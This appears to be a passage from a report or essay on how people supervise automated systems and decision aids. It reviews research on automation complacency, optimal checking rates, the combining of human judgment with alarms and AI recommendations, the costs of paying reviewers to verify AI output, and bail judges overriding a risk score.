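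The formula assumes that a failure stays visible until someone checks. Many don't. For example, a driver who glances away from the road may miss something that is gone when she looks back. Suppose each failure is visible for w hours and does a fixed harm M if the supervisor misses it. Each check then catches λ × w failures on average and prevents λ × w × M of harm. If that is more than k, each check is worth making, and the supervisor should check every w hours to catch every failure. If it is less than k, no check is worth making. As the machine becomes more reliable, the best rule therefore switches abruptly from checking every w hours to never checking.

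People sometimes check too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked people to predict a randomly fluctuating signal and choose when to take each reading. Participants were penalized for each reading and for inaccurate predictions. They consistently avoided long intervals between readings, even when long intervals were optimal. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out which task settings would have made each person's choices closest to optimal, much as one can infer a supervisor's beliefs from their criterion. However, the signal was always moving, so people learned something new from each reading. A supervisor whose machine works perfectly for weeks has much less encouragement to keep checking.

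### The flight simulation of 1993

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence that people check reliable machines too little. It reports two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants had to keep a marker on target by hand and manage the fuel supply while an automated routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and participants, who were on the loop for the engines, were supposed to notice and step in. They did four 30-minute sessions.

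The researchers defined reliability as the share of malfunctions that the routine caught. Of 16 malfunctions in ten minutes, a high-reliability routine caught 14, leaving two for the participant, and a low-reliability routine caught nine, leaving seven. Reliability stayed at one level throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine alternated between higher and lower reliability caught about 82 per cent of its failures, compared with about 33 per cent for people whose routine had constant reliability. When participants monitored the engines without automation, while still doing the other two tasks, they detected more than 70 per cent of malfunctions.

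When participants had only the automated routine to monitor, they detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and the vigilance decrement alone does not explain the misses. People seem to have missed failures because the tracking and fuel tasks left too little attention for the engine gauges.

Part of the difference between manual and automated monitoring would appear even if people followed the best rule. A person working without automation has 16 malfunctions to find in ten minutes, while a person with the high-reliability routine has two. By the square-root formula, the person without automation should check about 2.8 times as often. The formula fits the task only roughly, but it shows why a lower detection rate under automation doesn't prove that people relaxed too much.

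The gap between constant and alternating reliability is harder to explain in this way. If equal numbers of people were at each constant level, both groups would face an average of 4.5 failures in ten minutes. The formula then recommends almost the same amount of checking for both, at most 4 per cent more for the alternating group. Either the constant group checked too little or the alternating group checked too much, and we cannot tell which from detection rates. It may also make sense to check an erratic machine more often than its average failure rate suggests, because the supervisor learns from each check which state it is in.

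The experiment also differs from real supervision because even the high-reliability routine failed 12 times an hour, a rate few people would call reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, reports that later research found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. In another experiment, described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than when they monitored manually.

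### Do missed failures show complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. A supervisor who checks at the best possible rate will still miss some failures, or find them late, because she is sometimes looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher must therefore establish the best rate and show that people checked less often than that. Moray and Inagaki also argued, in a passage quoted in the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, that a badly designed system, rather than the operator, may be at fault when an operator seems complacent.

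Their objection is right about the logic. The 1993 experiment had no benchmark for checking and measured only whether people caught failures.

Researchers have since measured where people look. In one eye-tracking study that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises, participants who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen than those who caught them. Two other studies had similar results. This supports the explanation that attention moved to the manual tasks. But the studies compare participants with one another, and those who looked less may still have looked often enough if the others looked too often.

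In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) judged participants' checking against a standard that did not depend on other participants. They gave 24 people a simulated process-control task with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Participants were in the loop because they decided whether to act on each diagnosis. They could check a diagnosis by calling up the system's readings, and the researchers knew which readings were needed to verify it. On average, participants looked at too few of them. The score measured how much information participants checked, so it shows the typical shortfall but not how many people were complacent.

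Late in the experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants who followed it had generally checked less than those who didn't. But checking too little did not always lead to an error, so it makes sense to measure checking separately from its results.

This is the best of these answers to Moray and Inagaki, but it doesn't fully meet their demand. Complete verification is the best rule only if each check takes less effort than it saves on average. Suppose that verifying a diagnosis takes 1 unit of effort and acting on a wrong one wastes 50. If the aid is wrong once in 20 cases, each check saves 2.5 units on average, which is more than it takes. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, each check saves only 0.5, and a person who checks everything is over-checking. The experiment shows that people verified too little to be sure of the diagnoses, but whether they verified less than was worthwhile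 depends on how much effort checks take and errors waste, which the standard of complete verification leaves out.

### Showing people failures, and giving the task back

Some of Bahner and colleagues' participants had seen the aid fail during training, while the others had only been warned that it could. Those who had seen failures checked significantly more, though still not completely. A warning doesn't show a trainee what a failure looks like, and if the aid then works every time, her experience seems to contradict the warning.

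The right amount of exposure depends on the real failure rate. If training leads a supervisor to believe that failures are four times as common as they are, under the square-root formula she will check twice as often as she should, at a cost 25 per cent above the minimum. The same training would still help someone who had been checking at a quarter of the best rate, because her cost would fall from a little over twice the minimum to 25 per cent above it.

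Another remedy is to return the task to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996 with a version of the flight simulation. Participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and once the automation had resumed, they caught more of its failures than before. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) includes this effect among the benchmark findings that a computer model of human monitoring should reproduce. The period of manual work may revive a habit of looking at the gauges, or remind people what normal readings look like. During that period, however, the person has to do the automation's job and has less time for everything else.

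Changes to the display have been less successful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites two failed attempts to prevent the problem by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Evidently, people can have the gauges in front of them and still be attending to something else.

More information about the system's reasoning does not solve the problem either. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an automated recommender that was correct in either 65 or 90 per cent of cases. For half the participants, the display also showed which hazards the recommender had taken into account and how much each had changed its scores. This information made decisions faster and more accurate overall, and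 it removed the tendency to reject good advice more often when the recommender was less reliable. However, people accepted bad advice more often when the recommender was more reliable, and the added information did not reduce this effect.

People with the 90 per cent recommender were still more accurate overall than those with the 65 per cent one. They faced only 12 unreliable cases instead of 42, so they could miss a larger share of them and still make fewer errors. Gegoff and colleagues note that some theorists consider it a sensible adaptation to verify a system less when it has a good record. An employer who sees only that people catch a smaller share of errors after an upgrade could wrongly conclude that the quality of the work has declined.

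### Paying people to stay vigilant

So far the supervisor has borne the full loss from a missed failure. In most jobs, her employer bears that loss, while she does the work of checking. In work summarized by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative at the University of Pennsylvania, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. The rarer an AI system's errors are, the more it costs the employer to get a person to look for them.

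A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. An employer can't see whether a reviewer has really checked an item, so he pays her w for each item that turns out to be correct. The AI is wrong in a fraction ε of cases. Checking takes effort that she values at c, but it always finds the error and so guarantees her payment. If she skips the check, she loses only ε × w on average, because she is still paid whenever the AI was right. She will check only if ε × w is at least c, so w must be at least c/ε. With c = 1, the employer has to pay 100 per item if the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, and 1,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000.

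An employer may decide that this is too much to pay even when checking is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, checking is worth the effort whenever an error does more than 100 units of harm. But paying for it saves the employer money only if 1 per cent of the harm is more than 100, which means an error must do more than 10,000 units of harm. If an error costs 1,000, the employer would rather accept the AI's mistakes than pay for checking. Bastani and Cachon likewise conclude that a rational manager may do without the human, delay adopting the AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They recommend systems whose weak points are predictable, so that people know where to look.

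The result depends on how the employer pays. In the simplified version, a reviewer who earned 100 only when she caught an error would have the same incentive, and would cost the employer just 1 unit per item on average. The employer would need to know which reported errors are genuine. He could plant errors himself, as airports do with images of weapons. This would also give the reviewer a reason to check no matter how rarely the AI made errors.

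Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort, s, to spend on verifying the result. In their model, her net gain from verification is

(1 − pₐ) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s).

Here pₐ is the chance that the AI is right, b is what the worker gains from success, and ℓ is what she loses from failure. If she finds an error, she redoes the task at cost C_w and succeeds with probability p_w. The function φ(s) is the chance that she notices an error, and C_v(s) is the cost of looking for it. As pₐ approaches 1, the first part of the expression approaches zero, but C_v(s) stays the same.

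Their example values show how much her interests and her employer's can differ. Take a worker who succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks alone, with a checking ability of 1 and an efficiency of 0.5 on the model's scales. If the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, it is in her interest to check hard enough to find 58 per cent of its errors, while her employer would like her to find 67 per cent. If the AI is instead right 95 per cent of the time, with all else equal, it is no longer in her interest to check at all, though her employer would still like her to find 60 per cent of the errors. Even without her checking, the share of tasks that end in failure falls from about 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If she checked as much as her employer wants, it would be under 3 per cent.

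Huang and colleagues also find that the change can be sudden. Of two workers with almost the same ability to detect errors, one may verify the AI's work while the other accepts all of it. In their model, no one is biased or mistaken about the AI's accuracy, so better training in the dangers of automation would not remove this cause of under-checking.

Both arguments are mathematical models and depend on people weighing effort against reward as the equations assume. The Wharton summary reports no experiment on whether reviewers' pay has to rise in this way. Some direct evidence that effort falls when an AI seems likely to be right comes from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), where people tried less hard when they saw a confident prediction. The models fit the flight simulation less well. They can explain why people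 check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one, but not why people caught so many more failures when reliability alternated between the same two levels.

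## Alarms and detection aids: people who do worse than the aid alone

Many supervisors have a device that helps them interpret what they are monitoring by sounding an alarm, marking a suspicious object on an X-ray image or giving a score. They have two sources of evidence, their own observations and the aid's output, and either can be wrong. Researchers have calculated how accurate people could be if they combined the two well. In experiments, people with a good aid usually do better than they would without it, but often worse than if they had always followed it.

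### How to combine your own evidence with an aid's

In this example, a system fails in half of all cases, and a miss is as bad as a needless intervention. The supervisor's sensitivity (d′) is 1.5 and the aid's is 2. Their errors are independent, so a failure that looks harmless to the supervisor is no more likely than any other failure to look harmless to the aid.

The best rule adds the two pieces of evidence, weighting each by the d′ of its source. Both are measured on a scale where zero is the midpoint between working and failing, and one unit is one standard deviation. If what she sees is at −0.4, slightly on the side of correct operation, it counts for 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6. If the aid's reading is 0.5, it counts for 2 × 0.5 = 1. The total, 0.4, is above zero, so she should step in, although on her own evidence she would have let the system proceed.

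The weighted readings are logarithms of likelihood ratios, which is why she can add them. The average total is higher for failures than for working cases by d′h² + d′a², where h stands for the human and a for the aid. Its standard deviation is the square root of the same sum. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula for joint sensitivity that the first section used without deriving it:

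√(d′h² + d′a²) = √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5.

The weights don't have to be exact. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) also gives the formula for weighting both sources equally, (d′h + d′a)/√2. Here it comes to 2.47, almost as good as the result with exact weights.

Many aids give no reading and only sound an alarm or stay silent. The supervisor can still use a simpler strategy and require less evidence of her own after an alarm and more after silence. An aid with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold is right 84 per cent of the time, so the chance of failure is 84 per cent after an alarm and 16 per cent after silence. Her best criterion is then β = 0.16/0.84 = 0.19 after an alarm and 0.84/0.16 = 5.3 after silence. On the evidence scale, these criteria lie 1.11 below and 1.11 above the midpoint.

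The formulas in the technical supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give a joint d′ of 2.27 for the two-criterion strategy. Over 1,000 cases, the supervisor would make about 227 errors alone, and the aid 159. Together they would make 128 with the two-criterion strategy, and 106 if the supervisor made full use of the aid's readings.

### What people do with a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's decisions with seven strategies of this kind. In three experiments, 113 participants sorted images of random blue and orange dots, in which one colour made up 52 per cent of the dots on average. They played geologists sorting two strains of a mineral. Each judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time and that they could disagree with it. In two of the experiments, the aid also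 gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

The aid improved people's average d′ by 0.54. The table shows how far each strategy's prediction was from what people achieved, with all three experiments combined.

| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds both sources of evidence, weighted by d′ | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Adds both sources with equal weight | +0.92 |
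| Best contingent criterion | Shifts her criterion by the best amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Either is enough | Answers "orange" if she or the aid favours orange | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Follows whichever of the two is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on 93 per cent of occasions, at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

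These differences imply that people's d′ with the aid was roughly 2.7, compared with 3 for the aid alone and about 3.7 for the ideal combination. The average participant would have done better by copying the aid's answers without looking at the pictures.

Probability matching came closest, but people were probably not doing that, because they would then have sided with the aid far more consistently than they did. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted more flexible models to the data, they found that people moved their criterion in the right direction after each answer from the aid, but only about half as far as they should have. The criterion averaged −0.54 after "orange" and 0.60 after "blue", while the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. Meyer had found the same pattern in 2001, and it resembles the conservatism of listeners in the pitch experiment described earlier. Bartlett and McCarley also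 cite related work by Botzer and colleagues (2010) for the view that people choose these criteria badly.

A model in which each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however clear the picture is, fitted the data equally well. This model fitted only if the share varied almost evenly among participants, from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley find such wide variation unlikely and prefer the explanation that people shift their criterion too little. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the strength of the signal, because people who shift their criterion should override the aid mostly when their own evidence is strong.

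Neither the numbers showing the strength of the aid's evidence nor points for correct answers made a detectable difference. Equal weighting would have worked almost as well as the best weighting, so the difficulty of finding the right weights can't explain the shortfall. Participants may have ignored the numbers to save effort, though they could have used them with a very simple rule, such as following the aid when its number was high and trusting themselves when it was low. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, a further study by Bartlett and McCarley, found that changing how the aid presents its judgements did not help either.

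### Why better aids are used less well

The same half-sized shift can be harmless with a poor aid but harmful with a good one. Suppose the supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 is given yes/no aids of different quality. Without an aid, she makes 227 errors in 1,000 cases.

| Cases the aid gets right | Errors by the aid alone | Errors if she shifts by the best amount | Errors if she shifts half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
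| 60% | 400 | 219 | 221 |
| 85% | 150 | 123 | 143 |
| 96% | 40 | 39 | 59 |

With the 60 per cent aid, her reluctance to shift adds only two errors, because the best strategy is to ignore the aid almost entirely. With the 85 per cent aid, it adds 20 errors, but she still does better than the aid alone. With the 96 per cent aid, it also adds 20, and she does worse than if she had always followed the aid.

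The doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 per cent of the time, and found that people came closest to the best possible sensitivity with the least accurate aid. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) also varied the difficulty of the task. Its 127 participants fell furthest short of the best strategy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid is most useful.

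The shortfall seen with coloured dots also appears in face matching. Checking whether a stranger matches a passport photograph is harder than it seems. Carragher and Hancock (2022) report typical error rates of 10 to 20 per cent with good images and over 30 per cent with more realistic ones. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people had help from an automated facial recognition system, and found that these people consistently did worse than the system alone.

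### Feedback, and the temptation to contribute

People might use an aid better if they could see how their decisions turned out. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who inspected simulated products, half of them faulty. The students had an average d′ of about 1.8 on their own. Half then worked with a strong aid (d′ = 2.6) and half with a weak one (d′ = 1.05). Everyone received feedback in training, but only half of each group received it after every decision in the main task.

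With the strong aid but no feedback, the average d′ was 2.0, not reliably better than working alone. With feedback it rose to 2.5, almost as good as the aid by itself. The best possible result, calculated from the formulas for a yes/no aid, was about 2.8. Feedback therefore removed most of the loss relative to always following the aid, but people still gained nothing from having two sources of evidence. Feedback also doesn't guarantee good use of an aid, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants used theirs poorly despite receiving feedback after every image.

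The weak aid, which was right in 70 per cent of cases, lowered people's d′ from about 1.8 to 1.6, with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people should have ignored it. That would have been better than what they did, but if the aid's errors were independent of theirs, adjusting their judgements slightly after each cue could have raised their d′ to about 2.0. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an earlier estimate that aids are liable to do harm when their reliability is below about 70 to 75 per cent. The combination rule gives no such cut-off, so the harm must come from how people use weak aids, or from the time and attention that an aid takes up.

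The experiment gives little support to the popular explanation that people use aids poorly because they compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and follow whichever they trust more. Students who trusted the aid more did hold back more readily when it indicated that a product was sound, but students' self-confidence didn't predict how they used the aid. Students with the weak aid also followed it to some extent, although they trusted it less than themselves.

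Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the aid as a teammate and feel they should take some of its advice, however poor, and contribute something themselves, however good the aid is. This would explain both errors, but the experiment didn't test it. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend pairing people with aids only when the two rely on different information or methods, and otherwise giving the task to whichever is better.

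### Novices and trained baggage screeners

Students may not be a good guide to how professionals use an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 certified airport screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid, which they could switch off. The aid was 75 per cent reliable. It never missed a weapon, but sometimes raised an alarm over a harmless bag or marked the wrong object.

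Students had a d′ of 1.49 with the aid and 1.15 without it. Screeners did about the same with the aid (2.33) as without it (2.29). An expert should gain less than a novice from the same aid, because she has less to learn from it. But by the square-root rule, an aid that raises a novice from 1.15 to 1.49 should raise a screener from 2.29 to about 2.48. The rule is only a rough guide for an alarm that gives no graded reading, but it suggests that the screeners did not get the full benefit of the aid.

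The evidence that expertise made the difference is weak. Each group had only 15 people after one exclusion, and the difference between the students' gain and the screeners' gain narrowly missed statistical significance. Three of the screeners chose to work without the aid throughout. Guns and knives are also easy for trained screeners to recognise, and an aid might help them more with explosives.

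This aid never missed a weapon, so any bag it passed contained none. Yet students rejected about 12 per cent of those bags, and screeners about 4 per cent. The researchers had told both groups that the aid might sometimes fail, but not how. The screeners also agreed with more of its alarms, 76 per cent against the students' 58 per cent. Chavaillaz and colleagues think the screeners may have judged the aid's reliability better. But a screener who ignored the aid would still often agree with it, because both would usually be right.

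### False alarms and misses by the aid

Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold low, because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm. As a result, most alarms are false when emergencies are rare. For example, if a system fails in 2 per cent of cases, and its alarm sounds in 95 per cent of failures and 5 per cent of other cases, then every 1,000 cases will produce 19 true alarms and 49 false ones. The chance that the system is failing is therefore only 28 per cent when the alarm sounds, and about 0.1 per cent when it doesn't.

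An operator who learns that most alarms are false may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If the aid misses events, she has reason to doubt its silence, so she has to watch the raw data even when no alarm has sounded and has less time for other work. Researchers therefore measure compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) separately from reliance (holding back when it is silent).

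People are also more likely to notice false alarms than missed failures, because an operator who checks a false alarm finds nothing wrong but may never learn of a failure the aid missed. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, attribute the greater damage done by false alarms to this difference. They add that frequent false alarms can force a person to keep checking the raw data, so the two habits are not completely separate.

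Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be a serious mistake. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, the supervisor should step in whenever the chance of a failure is above about 1 per cent. An alarm that is right 28 per cent of the time is far above that threshold, so she should ignore it only if her own observations are at least 39 times as likely in a working system as in a failing one. Even if failures were 20 times rarer, the alarm would be right almost 2 per cent of the time, and she should still step in if she had no other evidence.

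Telling people about an aid's errors might help them respond sensibly. Knocton and colleagues asked 70 students to look for mines in sonar images of the sea floor, using an aid with a d′ of 2 that was right in 83 per cent of cases. The aid had two settings: one raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the empty images and missed 22 per cent of the mines, while the other raised false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. Every student used both settings, but the researchers told only half of them the false-alarm rate for each.

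Participants who weren't told became readier to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms, and their average criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. Those who were told barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09, and they also trusted the aid more. Their small change was about right, since the overall criterion of an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would fall by only about 0.05. The ideal observer would demand more evidence after each alarm from the less selective setting, because a smaller share of its alarms are correct, but would also face more alarms, and the two effects almost cancel out.

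The information did not make participants significantly better at telling mines from other objects. Both groups also did worse with the high-false-alarm setting than in their second session without an aid. The instructions, as printed in the paper, said that the device might detect fewer mines at the high-false-alarm setting, when it detected more. If participants read this version, it could have made them warier of that setting for the wrong reason.

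### Recommendations compared with evidence

A designer could avoid influencing people's answers by building an aid that doesn't recommend one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports an online experiment on this idea, in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. A control group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group saw a hypothesis-driven display, which offered evidence and showed where it was uncertain but made no recommendation.

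*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found no significant differences in accuracy or sensitivity between the groups, but their criteria differed. People without help were very cautious about saying a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16. A recommendation lowered this by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The hypothesis-driven display lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

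The paper treats the lower criterion as a bias, but whether the shift did harm depends on the base rate and how bad each error is. The paper's example is a forensic analyst who becomes too ready to identify a suspect. A strict criterion makes sense for that analyst, because a false accusation may be much worse than a missed match. If the two errors are equally bad and themes are present half the time, the best criterion is zero. The recommendations would then have moved people closer to it, and the hypothesis-driven display would have left them too cautious.

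The case for the hypothesis-driven display is also weaker than it looks from the significance tests. Its effect (0.09) is not far from the plain recommendation's (0.19), given that each has a standard error of 0.06. Only the recommendation with an explanation had a clearly different effect. People also took longer with the hypothesis-driven display, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for the plain recommendation.

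### Results across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for the same pattern across a much wider range of tasks. Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experimental studies, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

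Results varied widely around the average. The combination tended to do better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses occurred in decision tasks, while results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Most supervision consists of decisions, and as AI systems improve, more of them will outperform the people who check them.

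One objection is that many laboratory tasks leave people nothing to add. A participant may see the same picture or the same figures as a more accurate AI and find the same cases hard. The combination rule can take this into account. If ρ is the correlation between the two sources of evidence, among failures and among working cases alike, the best joint sensitivity is

√[(d′h² + d′a² − 2ρ × d′h × d′a) / (1 − ρ²)].

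The best d′ that a person and an aid can reach together depends on ρ, the correlation between the noise in their evidence. For a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2, it falls from 2.5 when ρ is 0 to 2.08 when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.75, it is exactly 2, so the person can't improve on the aid however well she combines the evidence.

This could explain why so many combinations of a person and an AI do no better than the AI alone, but not why some do worse. A person with nothing to add could still match the AI by accepting all its answers, provided she knew it was more accurate than she was. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, participants knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time. The experiments were also designed so that the aid's errors were independent of the participants' errors, which meant that participants had a good deal to add, but they still did worse than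 the aid alone.

The objection is stronger when the average loss is applied to a particular job. A supervisor may know something the AI doesn't, because she has spoken to the person concerned or can see that a sensor is broken. An employer can check this by having the supervisor and the AI judge the same few hundred cases separately. If she is often right where the AI is wrong, and her evidence helps identify those cases, combining their judgments could improve the results.

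## Bail judges who override a risk score

A supervisor who knows something that a formula leaves out may have good reason to overrule it. The psychologist Paul Meehl examined this possibility in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a review of about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending on parole. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, who often had more information.

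Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. A formula based on facts such as a professor's age and academic field gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor tells us that the professor has just broken his leg, we should expect him to stay at home. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but a person can see immediately that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

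Many facts seem to justify overriding a formula but don't. Suppose a formula is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases and both kinds of error are equally bad, so that an override is worthwhile only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. In 20 of the cases, the supervisor learns a fact that makes the formula 95 per cent likely to be wrong. If she overrides it only in those cases, she corrects 19 errors and introduces one, and the total falls to 132. If she also overrides it in 160 ordinary cases that seem special to her, where it is wrong about 13 per cent of the time, she corrects another 21 errors but introduces 139, and the total rises to about 249. Overriding it in 25 of these ordinary cases would be enough to cancel the benefit of the 20 justified overrides.

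Each override is easy to defend on its own, because nearly every case has some feature that the formula ignores, and the supervisor can usually explain why it might matter. To judge whether she chooses exceptions well, someone has to count how many of all her overrides were right. Some supervisors do choose well by this measure, including a group of child-protection screeners.

People may also override a formula because they have lost confidence in it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Participants earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They would have earned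 more by comparing how often each was wrong.

### Bail decisions in an American city

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who made this decision in 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges' task was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. The law allowed the judges no other aim, so researchers have an unusually clear standard for evaluating their decisions.

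The judges made the decisions, with a risk score to help them. The score adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It converts the totals into two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended release unless the new-arrest rating was 6, which happened in 16 per cent of cases. The report judges received also contained facts that the score left out, such as a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from the pretrial services officer. Judges generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes.

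The judges overrode the tool in 18 per cent of cases overall. They overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a judge overrides the tool's recommendation, the court learns whether the defendant stayed out of trouble only if she released him. If she detained him, nobody learns what he would have done, which is called the selective-outcome problem. Researchers can't solve it by looking at released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained the ones who seemed more dangerous based on factors the score doesn't include. Assuming that either none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct doesn't narrow the answer much, since the share of judges who did worse than the score could still be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

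Judges also differ in how lenient they are. One may override the tool because she wants to release more people, even though she agrees with it about who is most dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a rule that releases the same percentage of defendants as she does, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. A judge chooses better than the score if fewer of the people she releases commit misconduct than of those the rule would release.

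To work out the misconduct rate under the benchmark rule, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done. They relied on the court's rota. Among people arrested at the same time and place, it is close to random which judge hears the case, so judges see similar groups of defendants but release different shares of them. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores at or below a cut-off. For each judge, plot the share of these people she released against the misconduct rate among those she released. A judge who released all of them would reveal the misconduct rate of the whole group. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate that rate.
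2. Repeat this for other cut-offs. The results form a curve that gives the benchmark rule's misconduct rate at each release rate.
3. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the curve at her own release rate, and correct for chance variation, which is large for judges with few cases.

If the city had released every defendant, the misconduct rate would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent overall and 13.8 per cent among those the tool recommended releasing.

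The method allows judges to differ in how well they predict misconduct, but assumes that the pattern among the judges continues up to a release rate of 100 per cent. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the method needed little extrapolation for them.

### How the judges compared with the score

An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the benchmark rule, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the rule, an increase of about 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 per cent in the 2025 version in the Review of Economic Studies.

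The working paper also estimates that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the defendants the judges jailed were less risky, on average, than those they released. But the standard error is one percentage point for the 14.7 per cent estimate and 14 points for the 69 per cent estimate, so the evidence that judges did worse than the score is much firmer than the evidence that they did worse than chance.

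The judges might have had other aims. For example, a judge who cares mainly about violent crime could look unskilled if researchers treat a missed court date as equally bad. To check this, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated harm to society, and found that 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the score. When they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone else, the share was still at least 87 per cent. When they used a more sophisticated machine-learning score, it rose to 95 per cent.

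### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the score, and the differences between judges weren't due to luck alone. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance variation.

The estimates were too noisy to identify every judge in the top 10 per cent, so the researchers separated the judges who were at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the score from everyone else. Compared with the benchmark rule, the weaker group raised the misconduct rate by 3.5 points and the better group lowered it by 1.5 points. The two averages imply that the better group handled about a fifth of the cases, so it must have included some judges outside the top 10 per cent.

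Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and released similar shares of defendants at each score. Experience, political party, a law degree and work as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, although that estimate is imprecise.

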